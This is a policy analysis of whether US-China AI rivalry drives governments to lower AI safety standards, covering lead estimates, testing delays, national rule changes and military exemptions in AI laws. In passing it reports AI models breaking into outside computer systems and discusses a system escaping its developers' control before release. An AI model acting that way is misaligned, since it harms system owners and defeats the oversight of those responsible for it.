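Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. This average cannot be subtracted from the seven-month figure, because the two cover different periods and overlapping groups of models. GLM-5.2, for example, is both Chinese and open-weight, and CAISI thinks it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. An open-weight model from an American company would affect only the gap between open and closed models.

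### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri relies mainly on percentages to argue that leads don't last. On a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Part of this narrowing may have occurred because the tests had become too easy, since Epoch AI's index still shows a gap of months.

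Rivals copy each American advance within months, but by then American developers have usually made another. The overall lead can therefore last even though, as Abiri rightly says, individual advances spread quickly. An army whose models were always seven months ahead of its rival's would have a lasting advantage.

There is better evidence for a narrower version of his claim, that extra effort has not widened the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power, yet puts China only six and a half months behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in an AI newsletter, also remarks that American companies don't seem able to widen their lead despite their resources. If 16 times the computing power has produced a lead of only about half a year, dropping a safety rule is unlikely to add much to it.

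Restricting China's access to chips may do more to preserve the lead. Abiri doubts this and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had reduced innovation at the affected firms. But the study covers chip companies, so it can't show how a chip shortage affects a Chinese company that trains models. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American chips.

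### What studies of other industries show

The second assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri notes that much of the research on this concerns environmental rules. He cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as proof that such rules consistently encourage innovation, and credits California's mandate for zero-emission cars with starting the electric vehicle revolution. In a review he also cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato conclude more cautiously that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

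Abiri needs only the cautious conclusion, which also transfers to AI more easily. Emission rules encourage inventors to work on what the law requires, so an AI testing rule might produce better tests and more reliable models without making any model more capable sooner. A car company can recover the cost of a rule over many years, but a country that leads by seven months could lose its lead long before the benefits of a rule offset its burdens.

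Abiri's examples from finance and medicine compare one kind of regulation with another. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision, and firms in it got to market 40% faster than those that went through the usual authorisation. In the United States, Congress began reforming drug approval in 1992, and the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. These cases show that regulators can become faster, but not how firms would have done without regulation. Even the faster drug reviews took longer than America's average lead in AI.

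Research on digital companies is more relevant to AI. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's lag behind the United States mostly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. She accepts that Europe's digital rules impose real costs, especially on smaller firms.

Abiri's evidence about AI itself is thin. IBM says adopting common data standards cut the time it spends clearing data from outside suppliers by 58%, but this is one company's account of its own programme. He presents a survey of institutional investors as evidence about AI regulation, although it asked about digital assets. He also cites a game-theoretic model in which minimal AI regulation is never best for consumers, but a policy can be good for consumers and still slow a country's AI development.

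He acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. Similar AI paperwork would matter little to OpenAI or Anthropic, which El Financiero reported were both seeking trillion-dollar valuations in 2026. It could do more harm to a small defence start-up.

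Together, these studies make it plausible that a good AI rule would cost little, but none measures how many weeks such a rule would take.

### When a delay would use up a lead

Government tests in 2026 give a more direct measure of how long testing takes. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. The British and American testers published their preliminary cyber results before it was downloadable, so they took at most 11 days.

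China's reviews have been both slow and fast. In 2023 its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while they finished a security assessment, according to research that Abiri cites. After China's rules for such services took effect that August, eleven companies had approval within three weeks.

The table shows how much of its lead a country would use up if it delayed each new model for as long as these reviews took. Epoch AI puts the average lead over China at seven months and the minimum at four.

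| Review | Time taken | Share of a seven-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber test of Kimi K3 (2026) | At most 11 days | 5% | 9% |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026) | 22 days | 10% | 18% |
| China's review of ERNIE Bot (2023) | About 6 months | 86% | 150% |
| Median US drug review | 9.9 months | 141% | 248% |

A mandatory test would probably take longer than CAISI's, because a developer whose model failed would have to fix it and try again. Even so, a one-month hold would not close the gap under any of these estimates, unless Kimi K3 has already erased it. A six-month hold would close the gap unless it is near the top of the range.

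A fixed hold also shortens the lead only once. If every American model comes out a month late, a seven-month lead becomes six months and stays there, provided developers keep working on the next model during the hold. If Chinese regulators hold Chinese models for a month too, the lead doesn't shrink.

Rules that slow the research itself are different, because their cost builds up. Suppose that a country leads by *L* months, holds each model for *d* months, and has rules that slow its developers by a fraction *r*. If the rival slows by a fraction *c* because it has less to copy, the lead after *t* months is

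*L* − *d* − (*r* − *c*)*t*.

If a country has a seven-month lead and imposes a one-month hold, six months of its lead remain. If the rival doesn't slow at all, rules that slow the leader's research by 10% use up those six months in five years, and rules that slow it by 25% use them up in two. If the rival slows by half as much as the leader, the 25% slowdown takes four years to use them up. How much the rival would slow is uncertain. Interconnects doubts that copying is the main reason Chinese companies keep pace, and if it isn't, slowing the leader would slow them only a little.

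Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this kind of limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that because America is only six to nine months ahead, every month counts.

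Qian thinks such anxiety would persist however large America's lead, because people look beyond the models for signs that China is winning. They point to its electricity supply, for example, which is about twice America's. But China lacks the advanced chips needed to turn the extra power into useful computing, and Qian doesn't expect an American slowdown to change that. Some also worry that Chinese scientists are going home, yet 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still worked at one in 2025.

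### Whether speed makes a country safer

Abiri thinks the third assumption is the most dangerous. He expects AI to help propagandists and hackers first, then people trying to make biological weapons, and later to create the risk of losing control of advanced systems. Dropping rules to develop AI faster would remove the protections against all these dangers. He wants rules that require media files to carry a record of their origin, hold platforms responsible for harm they could foresee, and ensure that companies selling custom DNA keep screening orders.

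The four-month gap between closed and open-weight models limits what some of these rules can do. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and the model refused none. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and people who run it on their own computers can remove its safeguards. An American law that made American models refuse such requests might therefore hold off an attacker for only a few months, though defenders could use that time to repair their systems. Checks on DNA orders work whichever country's model an attacker uses, and they don't slow AI development.

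Brian Jackson (2026), a researcher at RAND, makes a similar case for protecting the places where people use AI in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He takes up the idea that countries compete in five ways: to develop the most advanced AI, use it in the economy, dominate the world market, apply it in armed forces and intelligence, and avoid a disastrous race to the bottom. He argues that the winner over time will be the country that keeps the most benefit after losses from accidents and misuse. A country that comes second in development could therefore end up ahead if it handles AI failures better.

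He illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the winner's. The table adds invented numbers, in which each country gains 100 a year from AI and the runner-up starts one year late.

| Winner's yearly cost of AI failures | Winner keeps | Runner-up keeps | Years until the runner-up is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 21 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 3.2 |

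Small savings make up for a late start only when AI failures cost nearly as much as AI is worth. If they cost more, the winner loses money from the beginning and the runner-up is better off at once. Jackson says the costs of AI incidents so far have been relatively modest, which puts the world nearer the first row than the last. His argument therefore supports insuring against a bad future more strongly than it supports predicting that careful countries will win. It also assumes that the winner never uses its head start to stop the runner-up.

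### If AI speeds up AI research

A seven-month lead could matter far more if AI began to do much of AI research. If an American developer built a system that tripled the pace of its research, and a Chinese developer built an equivalent seven months later, the American developer would by then have made 21 months of progress at today's pace, tripling its lead. The diminishing returns that Arbel and Tokson expect might not set in soon enough to prevent this.

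How much a rule would slow a developer in this situation depends on what it restricts. If the developer may use the system internally while the government tests it, a one-month hold on public release doesn't slow its research. If the rule also bans internal use for that month, the developer falls back to its old pace and loses the equivalent of two months of progress at today's rate. But the stricter rule would also do more to prevent a loss of control, because a system could escape its developers' control before anyone outside the company had used it. Abiri's claim that safety and speed rarely conflict is therefore least convincing here.

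### If armed forces have to hurry

Fast diffusion also gives governments a reason to hurry military adoption. Aaron Estes argued that when rivals have similar models, the army that deploys them faster has the advantage. Scharre's history of industrialisation supports this, since the countries that adopted the new technology early came to dominate those that didn't. So a general could accept Abiri's whole account of how quickly AI spreads and still want fewer rules for the armed forces.

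Scharre himself warns that armies which believe they are in a race may skimp on testing and field systems that cause accidents or unintended escalation. Some testing would also fit the Pentagon's timetable. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in 22 days, within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying new commercial models. Testing a weapon that includes such a model would take longer than assessing the model alone.

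How often the rules require a new test may matter more than how long each test takes. If an army needs two years to connect a model to its radios and command systems, a month of testing adds about 4% to the wait. But if the developer updates the model every two months and each update needs a month of testing before soldiers can use it, soldiers will have an outdated version half the time.

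## Whether governments have lowered AI standards because of rivals

A government's decision counts as a step in a race to the bottom if it dropped, delayed or weakened a standard and the government would have kept more of that standard had a rival behaved differently.

It is usually easy to check whether a government has lowered a standard. A failed proposal is weaker evidence than a repeal, because a government that declines to raise a standard has not lowered one. It is much harder to tell whether a rival was the reason, because a politician who names a rival may have other motives. Companies may want to save money, the rule may be badly drafted, or a new government may dislike its predecessor's policies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says that American companies have also invoked an AI arms race with China to oppose a federal privacy law and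 a 2022 package of antitrust reforms. The people who make this argument may believe it, but they use it against so many rules that we can learn little from it about why any one rule failed.

A race to the bottom also requires rival governments to lower their standards in response to each other. If Washington drops a rule because Chinese models are improving, but Beijing keeps its rules, only American standards have fallen.

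### The United States

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The White House justified the revocation in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) by saying that the order burdened companies and threatened "American technological leadership".

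Trump's revocation of Biden's order clearly removed a standard, but he would probably have revoked it even if China had had no AI industry. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order six months before DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington. That passage of the platform gave lost innovation and left-wing ideas as reasons and did not mention China. The replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), likewise calls for AI free from "ideological bias".

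#### Attempts to bar state laws

In 2025 Republican senators proposed giving states a share of $500 million for AI projects if they stopped enforcing their restrictions on AI for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* warned that America might otherwise cede its dominance to China, and objected to a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

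Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered "onerous". Such an order can put pressure on states but cannot repeal their laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), opens by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains".

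Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but later weakened it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the act in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure plausibly links rivalry with China to this weaker law, but Colorado had already postponed the act in August 2025, months before Trump's order, after businesses complained about it.

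In Utah, the White House helped stop a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. After a state House committee approved the bill without dissent, the administration wrote to a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The defeat left existing standards unchanged, and the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

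Industry opposes state AI laws partly for economic reasons unrelated to China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses.

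The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, its Democratic co-author began rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require more incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This change within weeks of an election suggests that party control matters at least as much as China's actions.

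#### The order that Trump postponed

The best-documented American case is from May 2026, when Trump cited the US lead over China as his reason for stopping a safety measure. The measure was an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before anyone else received them. Officials drafted it after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments.

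The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". His AI adviser, David Sacks, had telephoned him that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump before the cancellation. But a source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

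Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order in private. The main change cut the period for government access from 90 days to 30. Companies had asked for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

China's position can hardly have changed in those twelve days, so the lead alone doesn't explain why Trump first refused and then agreed. The lead could explain the shorter period, because if the United States is seven months ahead, a 90-day delay uses up about 42% of the lead and a 30-day delay about 14%. But companies that wanted to release their products sooner would have asked for the same change. Industry was also divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured voluntary vetting, although their own models would have gone through it.

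Rivalry therefore probably helped to weaken the draft, though nobody outside the White House can separate its effect from Trump's dislike of regulation. Even the draft let companies refuse the tests it proposed. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also states that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing. The order was weaker than the draft, but it did add a procedure to the voluntary testing that CAISI already did.

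Ten days after the signing, the administration took a much harsher step, a Commerce Department export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Governments use export controls to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so rivalry can also lead a state to restrict its own developers.

Five Democratic senators complained in August that such sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, and they asked for clear rules. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, quotes a researcher who thought the lower price of Chinese models mattered more. Sacks had also cited competition with China, but to argue against even a voluntary standard.

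#### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of safety failures in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The accord is voluntary. It names no government auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

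The accord lowered no existing standard, so it does not meet the first condition. It could still have done harm by taking the place of a stricter law, but that claim requires evidence that Congress would otherwise have passed one. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text leaves room for later "laws or regulations" and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

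Trump took a similar position after meeting Xi Jinping in November. He said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Concern about losing that value is a reason to avoid strict rules even without competition from China.

### Europe and Britain

The clearest example of a delay is in the European Union. Its AI Act places duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force six days before that date, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

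The European Commission's main reason for delaying the duties was that the bodies writing the technical standards companies were supposed to use to comply were late. The Commission had at first proposed to start the duties when the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. This is evidence that the problem was real, because the Commission would have had little reason to offer an earlier start if the missing standards had been a pretext.

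Europeans also worried about rivals. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act to keep Europe competitive. If Europe had been confident about its AI industry, it might have accepted a shorter delay. But these arguments are mostly about commercial rivalry, and the United States is also Europe's main military ally.

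The same Omnibus made some rules stricter. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

Britain's Labour government announced in July 2024 that it would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but its AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill to do so. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Britain therefore held back because of an ally's policy and competition for investment, and it had no existing binding standard for these models that it could lower.

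### Rules that governments have added

Several of the places where most advanced AI companies work or sell their products have adopted binding rules since 2024. These places would have few new rules if fear of rivals were steadily driving standards down. The table compares three laws that cover developers of the most advanced models. It measures model size by the number of calculations used in training.

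| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

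The European duties for these models took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines, a power the Omnibus left in place. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could face a fine of $3 billion, which is enough to matter even to the largest developers. The Commission's resolve is better judged by whether it fines American companies over Washington's objections than by the text of the law.

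California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both are weaker than earlier proposals. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had legislators lower the fines in her state's bill, which were originally $10 million and $30 million. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates against workers or applicants. Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026, although the industry association asked the governor to veto it.

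China has kept adding rules too. Since 2022 it has regulated recommendation algorithms, artificial images and voices, and chatbots that serve the public. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and in July 2026 it brought in rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Many of these rules protect the Communist Party's control of information, so they are not all safety standards in the Western sense, but they still create work for Chinese developers and slow them down.

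China's government has also softened its rules. Its April 2023 draft rules for public chatbots would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, issued three months later, called for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems that the public couldn't use. American competition or a weak Chinese economy may have contributed to the change. Officials may also have realised that no company could guarantee the accuracy of billions of pages of text.

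The United States has loosened its AI standards since 2025, but China has not loosened its own to match, which is the strongest evidence against a full race to the bottom in civilian AI. Chinese and American standards have moved in different directions, mostly for domestic reasons. But rivalry probably shortened the testing period in Trump's order and may have lengthened Europe's delay, so the evidence is weaker for the claim that rivalry never lowers a standard.

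### What happened to environmental and labour rules

Economists have studied races to the bottom in other fields for decades, usually by asking whether governments weaken rules to attract factories. A race can start only if governments believe that strict rules drive investment away. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found small effects for environmental rules, which suggests that governments gain less by weakening them than the theory assumes.

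Governments do watch one another, however. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), the political scientist David Konisky examined how often American states enforced federal pollution laws. A state's enforcement tended to follow that of the states it competed with for investment. If states were racing to the bottom, they would respond mainly when competitors enforced less. Konisky did not find that pattern consistently, and states also stepped up enforcement when their competitors did.

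Research on labour rules gives more support to the theory. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati compared countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The connection was stronger for how governments treated workers in practice than for their laws, and competition was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

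A list of AI laws in force can therefore miss a race to the bottom. A government could keep its AI law but give the regulator too few engineers to check anything, or grant every waiver that a company requests. Hegseth's monthly board can similarly waive Pentagon requirements without repealing them.

These studies are only a rough guide to AI. A government that fears military defeat may think it has just one chance, whereas a country that loses a factory can attract another. That would make a race to the bottom more likely in AI than in pollution control. But a country that releases unsafe AI is likely to suffer some of the harm itself, whereas it could push some of the harm from pollution onto its neighbours.

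### How strict rules spread abroad

Competition can also raise standards, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). He used the example of California's limits on car exhaust. California was too large a market for carmakers to abandon, so they built cars that met its limits. Other states could then adopt the same limits without losing any models. German carmakers that had already fitted catalytic converters for American buyers also had less to fear from strict rules in Europe, and more to gain, because their French and Italian competitors had not yet paid for the change.

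Anu Bradford applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She lists five conditions under which one market's rules govern companies everywhere:

- The market is large.
- The regulator is able to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies cannot escape by moving, because the rules apply to whatever they sell in that market.
- Companies find it cheaper to make one product for the world than a separate one for each market.

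The last condition divides AI rules into two groups. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and $50 million on tests that Europe requires. Training a second, untested model for other countries would make no financial sense, so everyone gets the tested one. But if Europe requires a notice to users, the developer can show it to European users alone. Rules about how developers train and test a model should therefore spread more easily than rules about how people use it.

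A company can also withhold a product from a market. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release a new image-and-text model in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company loses more by doing this when the market is larger.

American AI legislation already shows a California effect, with California's own law as the model. Utah's failed bill and the federal FRONTIER Act use the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as California's law, and the Utah bill also copied its 15-day reporting deadline. But a common model can also weaken stricter rules, as when Governor Hochul brought New York's bill closer to California's and the bill's fines fell.

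Neither effect has much influence on military systems. California could influence German carmakers because they wanted to sell cars there. China's state arms maker Norinco does not need European customers to supply the People's Liberation Army, so the EU cannot pressure it by restricting access to the European market. The EU AI Act also excludes purely military systems. Even if it covered them, a foreign regulator could not inspect a classified weapon, and few governments would delay one to satisfy another country's law.

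An army is also a large enough customer to order its own version of a product, as the Pentagon tried to do when it asked OpenAI for a tool that rarely refuses requests. Civilian rules may still improve the underlying model, because tests done before the military version is made can find faults that both versions would share. But those rules cannot control later changes to the military version.

Allies that buy weapons from one another are a partial exception. If several European armies bought only drones that had passed a common safety test, an American manufacturer might test every drone it made. That would raise standards among allies, but a rival that buys only from its own factories would have no commercial reason to follow.

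## Where national AI law exempts defence and national security

European regulators cannot make China's state arms maker or Europe's own armies follow the EU AI Act. Most AI laws leave out the defence establishment, meaning armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence agencies and their contractors. They do so through a security exemption, a clause that places military, defence or national security activity outside the law. The wording of the exemption determines, for example, whether a company that sells the same model to both soldiers and police has to follow the law.

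### What the European clause excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and exempts any AI system sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also exempts systems that are not offered in the EU but whose output is used there only for those purposes, such as an American service that analyses satellite images for a European army. In 2026 legislators amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but did not change this one.

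The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells a face recognition system to both police forces and an intelligence agency, it has to make the product comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The agency can still use the product to gather intelligence without following the Act, because the exemption applies to each sale and each use separately. An army can likewise use a civilian product for military work outside the Act, whether or not it modifies the product first.

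The exemption depends on what an AI system is used for, regardless of who uses it. A private contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence agency is exempt, but a police force that uses the same system to solve burglaries is not. An army that uses its drones to monitor road traffic is not exempt either, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that road safety is not a matter of national security.

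EU legislators gave their reasons for exempting defence and national security in *Recital 24* of the AI Act, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. They relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state alone. The Act rests on the EU's powers over the single market and data protection, which do not cover armed forces. Legislators also thought international law was a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

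The clause mentions AI systems but not AI models, although the exclusions for research in the same article mention both. This matters for general-purpose models, which companies use to build many different systems. A developer that sells such a model in Europe has duties under the Act regardless of how much the military uses it. France's armed forces can use Mistral's models for military work without following the Act, but Mistral still has to meet its duties for any model it sells to the public.

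### A drone-vision model from army to police

Suppose a German company trains a model that an army will use to find people and vehicles in drone video. The EU AI Act does not apply while the company develops the model and tests it with soldiers, or when the army buys it or uses it in combat. The company still has to fulfil its contract with the army, and the army still has to obey the law of war.

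If the army then uses the drones to look for people stranded by a flood, the purpose is humanitarian, so the Act applies to the model even if the operation lasts only a weekend. The army has to ensure that the model complies, and the Commission expects it to check before the first flight. The check might be brief, because finding flood victims is not obviously one of the uses the Act treats as high-risk. But an army that expects to help with floods would be wise to do the check in advance.

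Next, the company offers the model to a police force. It becomes the system's provider under the Act and has to ensure that the model complies before selling it. The police force becomes the deployer, which has fewer duties. How much each has to do depends on how the police want to use the model:

| Police use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Finding a lost walker | Probably few duties |
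| Recognising faces in recorded video | High-risk, with extensive duties |
| Recognising faces live in a public square | Prohibited, except to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects of listed crimes |

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) expect that most military systems put to civilian use would count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, document its data, provide for human oversight and meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. The Omnibus delayed most of these duties until December 2027. The ban on live face recognition has applied since February 2025, and police who rely on an exception normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first.

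The police might instead buy the model to find lost walkers and later retrain it to recognise faces. By changing its purpose, they would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

The training data could be the hardest problem for the company. If the model learned from classified battlefield footage, the company may be unable to show a regulator where the footage came from or who appears in it. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who says that a check at the point of civilian sale comes too late. By then regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what they assumed. The company might have to retrain the model on other data, which would use up much of the saving from selling the same product to both military and civilian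 buyers.

Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that military AI already has to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards could catch many faults, but they serve a different purpose, so an army may test whether a model can tell a tank from a lorry in fog and have no reason to test whether it confuses two shoppers' faces.

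Finally, suppose an intelligence agency asks a contractor to run live face recognition in the same public square to gather intelligence. The Act does not apply to that use, even if the camera, the software and the people in the square are the same as in the police operation and only the purpose differs.

### Four other exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Countries that join also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. Constantino and van der Linden describe a December 2023 draft that exempted only "essential" national security interests. Negotiators dropped "essential" from the final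 text, which widened the exemption.

The United States has no general federal AI law, so its exemption is in the rules for government agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to provide human oversight, but it exempted AI that forms part of a "national security system". A federal statute defines this as a system, run by an agency or its contractor, that involves intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons, is critical to a military or intelligence mission, or must be kept classified. The statute does not treat routine administrative software as critical to a mission, so the budget office's rules could cover an unclassified payroll tool at the Pentagon, while a tool that plans air strikes is exempt.

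South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security. A presidential decree specifies which systems qualify. Companies can therefore tell more easily than under the European clause whether a system is exempt, but the government can also widen the exemption without new legislation.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that builds a model only for the People's Liberation Army falls outside them without a military exemption. Cheverton (2025) writes in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, that no existing or proposed Chinese AI rule covers the government's own use of AI. She doesn't expect this to change, since the rules serve to preserve the government's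 control over information.

| Rules | What they leave out | Who decides | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Companies and users at first, then regulators, and finally the Court of Justice | National law, the law of war and human rights law |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence, and national security activities if a country chooses | Each country, for national security | International law, including human rights treaties |
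| US rules for federal agencies (2025) | AI that is part of a national security system | The agency responsible, using the statute's definition | Separate rules for defence and intelligence agencies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used only for defence or national security | The government, by presidential decree | The Act names no substitute |
| China's generative AI measures | Any service not offered to the public in mainland China | The regulators who enforce the measures | Rules that the armed forces set for themselves |

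A rival state cannot learn from any of the five laws how armies test military AI. For example, a Chinese planner who reads the EU AI Act learns a good deal about how European companies must test a hiring tool, but nothing about how European armies test a targeting tool. Even a government that kept strict internal standards for military AI could not cite these laws as proof.

### The case for leaving defence out

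Cheverton, who worked at Britain's defence ministry for 15 years, says the AI Act could never have applied directly to military AI because the EU has no authority over defence. Constantino and van der Linden doubt that the treaty required such a broad exemption. They cite *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. That case was about telephone and internet companies storing their customers' data, which EU law already regulated. The judgment therefore gives the EU a good argument for regulating companies that sell AI to both soldiers and civilians, but a much weaker one for regulating a missile guidance system that a defence ministry builds for itself.

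Csernatoni (2024) argues in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* that the case for purely national control is weakening. Military AI has effects across borders, and EU countries already cooperate through the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research. These are reasons for governments to give the EU more power over military AI, but they do not show that it already has that power.

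An agency exempt from an AI law can still be bound by other laws. The Netherlands' 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires its security services to use accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithms. Constantino and van der Linden accept that these duties may resemble the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and accuracy, but they ask what happens in countries whose intelligence services have a worse record. The exemption may remove the only effective protection in some member states even if it does little harm in others.

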